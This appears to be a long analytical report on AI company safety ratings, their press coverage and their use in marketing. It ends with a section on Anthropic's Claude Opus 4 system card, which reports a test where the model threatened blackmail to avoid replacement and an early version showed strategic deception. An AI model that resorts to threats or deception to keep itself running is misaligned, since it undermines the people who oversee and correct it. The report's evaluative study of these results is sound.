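Some panel members are also campaigners. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI and founded the organisation Evitable. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. The panel also includes Sharon Li, who researches the reliability of AI systems at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

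The institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Not working for an AI company protects reviewers from one kind of bias, but it doesn't make them neutral about how dangerous AI is or how much a company should do to earn an A.

This bias would probably affect the level of the grades more than their order, because a reviewer who thinks the whole industry is reckless will mark every company down. A different team's study of the White House pledges also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in its top three. There is no similar check on whether the leaders deserve Cs instead of Bs, because that depends on the reviewer's standard.

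The risk of bias is greater for indicators that reward a company for its opinions. Besides the indicator on superintelligence, the information-sharing domain includes indicators on whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how the company engages with safety legislation. The institute criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying such risks, which someone who agreed with Mistral would see as an honest difference of opinion.

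### Open-weight models and Chinese companies

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

This objection applies most to the current harms domain. One indicator there covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but prevention is very difficult once customers have the weights. Another covers watermarks, which users of an open model can often remove. The four benchmark indicators may also underrate Mistral, since they test models without the controls a customer might add.

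But these six indicators cannot explain Mistral's result. With equal weighting, Mistral would need close to full marks on all six to reach a D- overall, and no company got higher than a B- in this domain. Mistral also failed in risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its model weights, and Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul.

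The journalist Nihal Krishan notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) that the top four companies are all American and have closed models. But xAI, an American company with a closed model, scored close to DeepSeek, a Chinese one with an open model. Tegmark told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest, but declined to speculate. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

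Chinese companies are also difficult to grade. The institute observes that American companies tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese ones may follow draft laws and government standards instead. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and lets them decide how much credit compliance deserves. Some indicators still suit Western companies better. One covers reporting to a G7 scheme, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not based in a G7 country, according to the files.

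### Why graders disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Graders disagree most clearly about how Meta and Google DeepMind compare. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, by two points in its July 2025 ratings and by one point in its later paper. But AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

| Grader | What it scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Written safety frameworks | 20% | 22% in July 2025, later 21% |
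| AI Lab Watch | Actions to avert catastrophic risks | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute | Practices in six domains | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Stanford index, 2025 | Disclosure about the main model | 41 out of 100 (Google) | 31 out of 100 |

Google DeepMind's two scores of 20% match by coincidence, since the scales have nothing in common. Meta's scores differ because SaferAI credits only written commitments. Meta's framework is clearer than Google DeepMind's about which outcomes it is meant to prevent, and SaferAI doesn't count Google DeepMind's published safety research.

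AI Lab Watch scored companies on what they were doing, including their planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and prove hard to make safe. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for this planning, the highest score of seven companies, and Meta 0%. For sharing information about risks, Google DeepMind got 13% and Meta 0%.

The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six domains, but its lead is smallest in safety frameworks, where it has a C and Meta has a C-. The gap is much wider in risk assessment, current harms, existential safety and information sharing. The institute drew on material from both of the other graders, so its grades are not fully independent confirmation.

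The dates also differ. AI Lab Watch graded Meta before Meta published its 2026 framework and its detailed safety report on Muse Spark. Meta's 5% score may have been fair at the time but may not reflect its conduct in 2026.

Graders can disagree about whether openness is good. AI Lab Watch wanted companies to share information about incidents and risks but keep some research on AI capabilities private. In Stanford's index, a company earns points for disclosing how it built its model, including details that could help competitors build a similar one.

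The AI Safety Index differs from the newer Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the newer index tests how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on it without having a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

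### What became of AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, then evaluated several companies against the list. He described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He later rewrote the scorecard from scratch, and a group called Lightcone designed a new website for it.

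In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the scorecard's creator wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader objected that the website still focused mostly on the numbers.

AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, so its percentages describe companies as they were more than a year ago. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of safety research, but staff had to add newer papers and research from companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered.

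## How the press reported the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to put "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. That pressure depends on people hearing about the grades, mostly through the news. Nine news stories, five on the December 2025 edition and four on the July 2026 edition, give some idea of what people learn. The sample is small, hand-picked and limited to English, so the counts below are not reliable evidence about press coverage in general.

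### One index, several stories

In December, Reuters led with the claim that companies fall short of "emerging global standards", a phrase from the institute's press release. Neither the release, written by Cumming, nor the Reuters story, as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer under the title *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), identifies those standards.

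In the Euronews article *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, Davies (2025) reported the finding that no company has a plan for controlling superintelligence and quoted Max Tegmark on American law. NBC News Clone carried an unofficial copy of an NBC News story under a more general headline, *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*.

Tech Brew and Fortune ran the same article under different headlines. Tech Brew published it first as *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*. Fortune republished it as *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025), with a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". All three did get an F for existential safety, as did Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But existential safety is one of the index's six domains, and Meta, DeepSeek and xAI each got a D overall.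 Someone who read only Fortune's headline could easily think they had failed the whole index.

In July, Axios reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at stated danger thresholds. A reporter who looked only at the grades would have missed this. Between December and July, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers may have given credit for other improvements.

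WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short written introduction to a public radio interview, gave the same account. The guest was Ina Fried, Axios's chief technology correspondent, so this was not an independent reading of the index.

The news agency AFP's story, which the South African broadcaster eNCA published as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, instead opens with the industry's failure to combat "existential" threats and describes all nine companies as failing in this respect. Six of them did receive an F for existential safety, but the top three received very poor passing grades.

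A month later, the trade publication eWeek published *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) for businesses that buy AI products. Its headline is the plainest of the July group, and readers can check it against the results table in a few seconds.

### The "most harmful" AI

The Independent's December 2025 headline, *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, is the hardest to match to the index. The article never identifies this AI. The headline puts "most harmful" in quotation marks, but the phrase doesn't appear in the article's text.

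Readers might guess Alibaba Cloud, which the article places last overall. Alibaba's D- owed a lot to its Fs in safety frameworks and existential safety, two domains that concern policies and plans. The domain closest to the headline is current harms, where xAI came last with an F. Alibaba got a D+ there, the same as Meta and DeepSeek and one step above Z.ai.

Even xAI's F would not justify the headline, because the index cannot identify the most harmful AI, and the institute didn't claim that it could. Reviewers grade current harms partly on safety benchmarks and privacy practices, and they don't estimate how many people a product has hurt. Such an estimate would also have to account for how many people use each product. Cumming attributes the lower grades in this domain largely to "horrific incidents involving ChatGPT", yet OpenAI received a C-, well above xAI.

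### What the stories told readers

The table shows whether each story describes the evidence behind the grades, mentions the institute's campaigning, includes a company's reply, and reports something a named company did or failed to do.

| Story | Main claim of the headline | Evidence | Campaigning | Company reply | Specific conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Companies miss global standards | No | No | Google DeepMind, xAI | No |
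| Euronews, by Davies | No company has a superintelligence plan | No | Yes | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| The Independent | A study reveals the "most harmful" AI | No | No | OpenAI, Google | No |
| NBC News, copied by NBC News Clone | Safety practices fall short | No | No | OpenAI, Google | Yes |
| Tech Brew | Companies get poor marks | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Axios | Companies retreat from pledges | Yes | Yes | Mistral | Yes |
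| AFP, on eNCA | The industry falls short | Yes | No | Mistral | Yes |
| WBUR | Companies weaken commitments | No | No | None | Yes |
| eWeek | No company beats a C+ | Yes | No | None | Yes |

Four of the nine stories describe the evidence, three mention the institute's campaigning, six include a reply from a company, and seven report specific conduct. The Reuters and Euronews stories contain no letter grades in their text.

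Some news reports gave only part of the background to the index. NBC reported that eight experts had graded companies on 35 indicators, but did not say what the experts had read. Reuters described the institute as a nonprofit that raises concerns about AI. It also mentioned the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, but did not say that the institute had organised it.

Only Axios told readers that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Euronews and The Independent both quoted Stuart Russell's demand that companies prove they can keep the risk of losing control extremely low. Neither mentioned that Russell was one of the graders, so readers could assume he had no part in the assessment. The Independent also attributed the assessment to experts "at" the institute, although the graders were an outside panel.

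The best stories gave readers facts that were useful even without the grades. According to Davies, reviewers faulted Anthropic for starting to train on users' conversations by default, and credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their findings uncensored. NBC reported that DeepSeek publishes neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy. The Reuters story included neither grades nor findings about particular companies.

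Details also disappeared or changed as outlets repeated stories. La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), a shorter Spanish version of the AFP story in a Paraguayan newspaper, left out Mistral's reply and every company's rank except Anthropic's. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025) opened with the four companies that Reuters had named as examples, although the index covered eight. AFP itself mistakenly placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual ranks, after correctly putting DeepSeek behind seventh-placed xAI earlier in the same story.

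### A funding link between the grader and the press

NBC disclosed at the end of its story that the reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms and has received money from the Future of Life Institute.

Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC about this arrangement. The complaint concerned an October story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits, including the institute, not the index coverage. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre keeps its funding separate from its fellows' work and never directs coverage. People at several newsrooms told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors.

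Nothing in the NBC story suggests that the money influenced it. The reporter explained who had graded the companies and included statements from OpenAI and Google. Even so, the institute helps pay for some of the journalism that might examine its grades, and readers can take that into account only if the newsroom discloses it.

### How companies answered reporters

Only four companies have a reply in any of the nine stories: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral.

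OpenAI gave Euronews and NBC the same statement, calling safety "core to how we build and deploy AI" and mentioning its research, safeguards and testing. Google gave both outlets and The Independent the same passage about its Frontier Safety Framework, and Reuters quoted a few words of it.

These statements barely address the criticisms printed beside them. Davies reported that reviewers had faulted Google DeepMind for paying its outside evaluators, which weakens their independence. Google's reply does not mention evaluators. OpenAI's critics objected to its unclear danger thresholds, its lobbying against state laws and its lack of independent oversight. OpenAI's statement relates only to the last objection, referring to tests with unnamed "independent experts".

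This isn't an admission, since reporters may have asked a general question or cut the details from a reply. The Independent's editing even changed the meaning of OpenAI's statement. OpenAI said that independent experts help to test its models, but in the edited version it is also working with them to build its safeguards.

xAI sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies", apparently as an automated response. The other six companies, including OpenAI, did not immediately answer Reuters. Euronews later updated its story to add the replies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so early readers saw a more one-sided version.

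None of the stories includes a statement from Anthropic, which ranked first in both editions, so the July coverage reported the panel's criticism of the company's military work without its response. Anthropic had not responded to Time about the 2024 edition either.

Mistral was the only company to challenge the grading itself, arguing that it suits closed models better than open ones. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. Mistral did answer AFP and Axios, but that was after publication, when its explanation could no longer affect the grade.

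None of the four companies disputed a specific fact in any of the nine stories. This is only weak support for the index's accuracy, because a company could have corrected the evidence in the survey or directly with the institute instead.

### Why grades make news, and what goes missing

Reporters don't need to explain that a C+ is mediocre, because almost everyone has received school grades. Lee (2025) called the index a "report card" in the Los Angeles Times article *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, and Tech Brew joked that companies wouldn't want to stick it on the fridge. Grades also let reporters compare Anthropic with DeepSeek in one sentence, without describing either company's policies.

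A new edition every few months gives the press another story about which companies have risen and fallen. The Future of Life Institute encourages these stories. In July 2025 it announced its results with the news that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. A year later it wrote in *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a newsletter for more than 60,000 subscribers, that Mistral had scored "dead last". Its page for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) also lists outlets that have featured the index, including Reuters, Axios and NBC News.

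Changes in rank can mislead, however. AFP and Axios both reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth in July 2026. Meta's score did improve, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai had dropped below that score. Only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth the previous December.

An overall grade also hides large differences between domains. Anthropic's C+ in July included a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. A business worried about disclosure and a citizen worried about losing control of AI would draw opposite conclusions from those grades. eWeek was the only one of the nine whose text gave grades for more than one domain, although The Independent printed a picture of the ratings.

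eWeek was also alone in stating the evidence cut-off, and it explained that later changes had not affected the grades. The NBC story shows why the date matters. It discussed Google's Gemini 3 and a DeepSeek model released that week, then reported that DeepSeek fails on many safety considerations despite its new model's abilities. Both models came out after that edition's cut-off. Readers could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the panel had considered both.

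No story mentioned that a few hundredths of a point can change a company's letter grade, or that reviewers might have disagreed. Reporters could have worked out from the published scores that such small differences can change a grade, but not whether the reviewers disagreed.

### Use in political argument and purchasing

The institute uses the results to argue for regulation. When it published the July 2025 edition, Tegmark said the findings showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that only legally binding standards would solve the problem. In December he told NBC that the "only reason" for so many low grades was that AI faces fewer regulations than sandwich-making. He told Tech Brew he wanted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Companies would have to prove to this agency that a model is safe before selling it.

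The low grades are consistent with this argument but cannot prove it. They show that companies fall short of the panel's standards under present rules, but they don't show how the companies would act under stricter ones. Comparing countries doesn't prove it either. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that China already regulated advanced AI while the United States and Britain did not, yet the Chinese companies ranked at the bottom. The index may give too little credit for obeying the law, or Chinese rules may not cover what the panel looks for. In either case, regulation cannot be the "only reason" for the differences in grades.

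The United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, also published a blog post that reproduced the 2024 scorecard and called Anthropic's C the "lone bright spot". The post used the grades to argue that even the most safety-conscious companies have far to go. This brought the index into public debate, but a blog post carries much less weight than a citation in a bill, an official inquiry or a shareholder proposal.

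eWeek recommended the index to businesses as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves, but warned against treating it as a ranking of safe products. It advised buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any important change to a safety commitment. The answers would give a buyer newer and more relevant information than the grade, especially since the article appeared on 9 August, more than two months after the index's evidence cut-off.

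## IBM's top score and the reading of grades as endorsements

Some companies use their grades in marketing. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in Stanford's 2025 index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models, and it cites that score in articles about responsible AI and on a product page about safety. Press coverage called Anthropic the "safest" AI company after it ranked first in the AI Safety Index. Readers can misread a grade by mistaking a high rank for a high standard, mistaking one quality for another (such as disclosure for safety), or applying an old grade to new models.

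### From disclosure to "responsible AI"

IBM Research publicised the score under a headline calling IBM's Granite models "a leader in responsible AI". The line below the headline said more exactly that Stanford had singled out the models "for their transparency". A company can be transparent about careless work. It could also disclose nothing about its model's risks or built-in safeguards and lose only ten points. With full marks elsewhere it would score 90, while Writer, which came second, scored 72.

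IBM gives other reasons for calling itself responsible. It says it filtered its training data for hate speech and pirated content, worked with outsiders who attacked the models to find weaknesses, and wrote about 80 policies on how the models should handle sensitive questions. These steps are relevant, but this is IBM's own account. Stanford's score shows that IBM published a lot of detail about its work, but not how good the work was.

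IBM also cites "external validation from two independent organizations", presumably including Stanford, in support of "the sales pitch". The pitch there is about transparency, but just before it IBM claims that the models "can withstand adversarial attacks", and it ends the article by telling businesses they can depend on the models "whatever their business needs". No indicator in the index tests either claim.

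IBM lists the ranking on its product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, under "Industry-leading transparency". That description is accurate, but a buyer looking there for information on safety and security could easily take the ranking as evidence of both.

GovTech's *IBM’s Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*, a sponsored article about IBM's earlier score of 64 in the 2024 edition, shows the change of meaning most clearly. IBM writes that it is committed to transparency so that AI affects people "as safely and equitably as possible", and that Granite was "the clear leader" in the index's risk mitigations category. That category covered what companies disclosed about their mitigations, but IBM's sentence doesn't mention disclosure, so it seems to mean that Granite had the best safeguards.

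AI21 Labs made a stronger claim based on its score of 75 in the same edition. In *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index* (2024), the company says that outperforming its rivals on transparency makes it "the vendor of choice" for businesses that want reliable AI systems, although the index does not measure reliability.

IBM did worse in other assessments. It had published no safety framework by March 2025, despite its promise at Seoul, and it earned no points for protecting model weights in the study of the White House pledges. These results don't prove that IBM is irresponsible, but they show that a disclosure score establishes little about responsibility in general.

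Companies do nothing wrong by advertising the score itself. Wan and colleagues hope that clients, consumers and investors will use the index to press for more openness, and a company that wins customers with a good score has a reason to keep disclosing. High scorers don't always take the chance to publicize their results. Meta came first in 2023 but declined to comment when a reporter asked about it, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023).

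### IBM's case that disclosure helps customers

IBM's best argument, made in IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, is that businesses building products on its models often have little idea what data went into a model. IBM has therefore released information about its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a format that software can read. It compares this to a bill of materials, the list of parts that manufacturers keep for a product.

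Customers could use such a list to check dataset licences, compare models, or confirm that a model meets their own security policies before they use it. If someone tampered with a dataset, customers could identify the affected model versions. In Europe, the list would also help them show regulators how a model was developed.

These are real risks, and customers can't assess them if a supplier keeps its data sources secret. A bank choosing between two otherwise similar models has good reason to prefer the better documented one. But disclosure only lets the bank assess the risk, so its staff still have to read what IBM has published, and they may find problems.

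IBM's other evidence, a survey of 915 executives that it conducted with the University of Notre Dame, is weaker. Organisations that invested the most in AI ethics reported 30% higher operating profit from AI, on average, than those that invested the least. But the survey compared organisations by their spending on ethics, not by how much they disclosed, and profitable companies may simply have more to spend. Higher profits also wouldn't show that the products were less risky.

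The same article suggests that few customers choose a model for its transparency. It cites research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models earn about 96% of the revenue in the market for running AI models. Nagle told IBM Research that users of closed models "have no idea what's in the models they're using", and doubted that standard disclosures alone would make them switch. But AI21 Labs says companies have been asking all suppliers for greater transparency. Both could be right if customers ask for disclosure but care more about performance when they buy.

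### "The safest AI company in the world"

Krishan opened his July 2026 article by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". He meant it ironically. His headline puts "safest" in quotation marks, and he contrasts the description with the reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. He gives the company's grade, a C+, two paragraphs later. But people can repeat the phrase without the irony, and it is a much stronger claim than the experts made.

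The panel graded only nine companies, and IBM was not among them. It graded mainly precautions, but the danger a company creates also depends on its products. A company could take more care than any rival and still pose the greatest risk if it built the most powerful models. Krishan himself notes that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own.

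In November 2026, before Anthropic's planned public share sale, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders challenged the company's safety branding. In a statement that appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". Someone could accept every grade in the AI Safety Index and still agree with them, because ranking first in precautions doesn't settle whether a company should be building such systems at all.

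"Safest" is also a comparison, and the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. The Future of Life Institute asks even the top-ranked company, Anthropic, to restore its earlier promise to pause development, replace vague danger thresholds with numerical ones, and set stronger safeguards on military use of its models. The institute has never named a grade at which a company would count as safe, so readers would have to decide for themselves whether even an A- was good enough.

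Other coverage reported both the rank and the grade. Axios reported that Anthropic had come first "but received only a C+". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put both facts in its headline.

Anthropic does not appear to have advertised its first place. In November 2026 it promised research and products "that put safety at the frontier" in the main text of its home page, without citing any outside rating. The company filed for its share offering on 26 October, and the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) doesn't mention a ranking either. There, Anthropic connects its commitment to safety with its legal structure: it is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in it can elect a majority of the board.

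None of the other companies in the AI Safety Index seems to have used its place in marketing, most likely because the grades are too low. A C+ is much less useful for marketing than a score of 95 out of 100, particularly when one of the graders, David Krueger, calls the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the same page.

Anthropic also had a reputation for safety apart from the index. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf argues that the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while neglecting the everyday harms of current AI. Readers who already think of Anthropic as the careful company may readily assume that first place means "safe".

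### Old grades and new models

IBM's score of 95 is for Granite 3.3, the model listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). But IBM Research writes that its Granite 4.0 models "hold the number one spot", and the company has since introduced Granite 4.1. IBM still holds first place as a company, because Stanford has not published a newer edition. Granite 4.0 may well be as thoroughly documented, but nobody has scored it, and companies sometimes disclose less about a new model, as Meta did with Llama 4.

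IBM also calls its 95 the highest score in the index's history. This is true, but the previous record of 85 came from a largely different test.

IBM plainly misread an older rank. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe Granite's top-five rank in the 2024 edition of Stanford's index as outside recognition of IBM's decision to develop and release the models openly. According to GovTech's sponsored article, IBM sent Stanford its information for that edition in February, before it had open-sourced any model. Stanford therefore cannot have been rewarding the open release.

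Kate Soule, an IBM manager, was more careful when the company launched Granite 3.0, treating the old score as one the new model still had to earn. *IBM unveils Granite 3.0 AI models with focus on transparency and safety* reports that she said the Granite models rated highly in Stanford's index and that IBM aimed to uphold this with the new release.

AI21 Labs' advertisement is now out of date. The company's score fell from 75 to 66 in the next edition, and it stopped disclosing several facts about how it trained its model. The harder questions may explain some of the fall, but anyone who chose the company for its openness in 2024 would have needed to check again.

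The AI Safety Index has the same problem on a shorter timescale. The July grades relied partly on tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so its C+ doesn't reflect how it tested either model. Test results apply only to the model that the company tested, but other parts of the grade can last longer because a whistleblowing policy, for example, can stay the same through several releases.

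### How people read other ratings

Researchers have studied these misreadings mostly in finance, where ratings have existed for longer.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in how the agencies measured the same attribute explained 56% of the divergence, differences in which attributes they covered explained 38%, and differences in the weights they gave each attribute explained 6%.

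A high ESG rating therefore reflects much about the agency's choices as well as about the company. A company with several ratings can also advertise the best one. AI developers could do the same. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index tests models, not company practices, but has almost the same name as the Future of Life Institute's index. A developer that failed the institute's index but ranked first on the Artificial Analysis one could truthfully claim to lead "the Safety Index".

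Berg and his colleagues also found what they call the rater effect, in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This could affect the AI Safety Index, where the same experts may grade one company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may simply be better in all five, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a good overall impression also raised its grades.

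Ordinary investors read more into a rating than it contains. In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman (2019) studied what happened after the research firm Morningstar began rating investment funds from one to five globes for sustainability in March 2016. Morningstar rated each fund relative to others in its category, giving the top tenth five globes and the bottom tenth one. Investors moved more than $24 billion into the highest-rated funds and withdrew more than $12 billion from the lowest-rated. They responded to the globes and largely ignored the more detailed scores behind them.

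Hartzmark and Sussman also ran an experiment, in which people expected funds with more globes to earn better returns. The researchers found no evidence that these funds did. People liked a fund's rating and assumed that the rest of the product was good too. A buyer who reads a disclosure score as a sign of reliability makes a similar assumption.

Credit ratings show how little a disclaimer may achieve. Rating agencies have long warned that their ratings are opinions about whether a borrower will repay, not advice to buy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress to investigate the 2008 crash, concluded in its 2011 report that investors had often relied on the ratings blindly. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because regulations obliged some investors to use credit ratings, and no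 law yet attaches consequences to an AI company's grade. If a government or large buyer began to require a minimum grade, the disclaimers would probably matter even less.

There is less research on AI itself. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 about certification labels for AI systems. A label significantly increased people's trust in a system and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection but did less for worries about a model's performance.

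This shows that labels can change attitudes, at least in a survey where people have nothing at stake. It does not show whether people understand what a label covers. There appears to be no published experiment in which people saw an AI company's letter grade and explained what they thought it meant. Researchers could run a simple version by telling one group that Anthropic came first, another that it got a C+, and a third both facts, then asking each group how safe the company is.

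### Which safeguards work

Graders have several ways to discourage misreading, and some work better than others.

The Future of Life Institute asks its panel to apply absolute standards. If the panel had graded on a curve, Anthropic would have received an A for the same conduct. The low grades seem to have worked well, since most reporters mentioned Anthropic's C+ along with its rank and no company appears to have advertised its result. The three Fs make it hard for the companies at the bottom to claim success. But failing grades can lead readers to assume that every other company passed, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F without publishing a safety framework.

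Readers can confuse one quality with another even when a scale is absolute. Stanford's 100-point scale is also absolute, and IBM scored about twice as high as Anthropic on it. Anyone who took both indexes as measures of safety could not reconcile them.

An index's name may offer more protection. Stanford put "transparency" in its title, and IBM and AI21 Labs both kept the word when they cited their scores. The exaggeration is in the headlines and sentences around it. The name "AI Safety Index" gives readers no such help, because it covers whistleblowing policies and lobbying as well as model tests. The Independent (2025) wrote in a photo caption that researchers had rated products like ChatGPT and Gemini, but the panel had graded the companies that make them.

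Disclaimers depend on other people to repeat them, as eWeek did in its advice to buyers. Date warnings have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute has added a link to the latest edition at the top of its December 2025 results, and Artificial Analysis tells readers of its launch article to check the live leaderboard for current scores. These notices help people who visit the graders' websites, but a customer reading about Granite 4.0 on IBM's website gets no such warning.

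A grader could also set terms for how companies use its results, such as requiring them to name the model and the date. Neither Stanford nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have done this. Certification bodies already have such rules. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, a body that certifies a company's management system must not let the company imply that its products are certified.

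Even these rules don't prevent every imprecise claim. IBM's ISO 42001 certificate covers the system IBM uses to manage its work on Granite, as Gauthier and Leist correctly explain. But IBM Research describes the Granite models themselves as among the first large language models "to earn ISO 42001 certification".

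## How different readers took the Claude Opus 4 system card

People can misread a company's own safety report as easily as they can misread a grade. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card. One result, that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test, reached newspapers, Congress, the House of Lords and a United Nations conference. Most people who repeated this mentioned that it was a test, but many left out the conditions Anthropic had set up to produce that behavior.

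### What Anthropic reported

The blackmail test takes up three paragraphs of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

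Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, the model threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair if it was replaced. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers had therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

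Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. This is compatible with the 84% figure, which is the chance of blackmail once the model is in the scenario, while "rare" describes the model's behaviour more broadly. Estimating how often customers would encounter blackmail also requires knowing how often similar situations arise in normal use. Anthropic gave no figure for that, but wrote that the behaviour did not appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts.

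Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk", because the model generally preferred safe behaviour, had no coherent harmful tendencies and was bad at pursuing harmful aims by itself. But Anthropic accepted that the risk might have risen somewhat, because the model was more capable than its predecessors and people would probably give it more powerful tools.

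Anthropic did not say how many runs of the blackmail test the 84% was based on. It gave no rates for earlier models, writing only that they chose blackmail in "a noticeable fraction of episodes". It also reported no comparison in which the emails revealed the affair but the model faced no threat of replacement.

The card also includes results from Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early version of the model saved during training. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem it later reduced. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model but believed, based on its own similar tests, that the behaviour was roughly in line with that of other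 released models.

### News headlines

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* suggests that notice of removal is enough to trigger blackmail. The article itself is much better, explaining the fictional company, the instruction about goals and the choice between blackmail and accepting replacement, though it omits the 84% blackmail rate. It also reports that the behaviour did not represent "fresh risks", which is slightly more reassuring than Anthropic's conclusion that it did not represent a major new risk.

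The headline of Shibu (2025), *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, is wrong. The 84% blackmail rate came from a test in which a fictional engineer had a secret and the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, so it does not predict what will happen to a customer who switches the model off. The article itself gives both the rate and the two options, but it also says the rate was "much higher" than for previous models, which nobody could know from the card.

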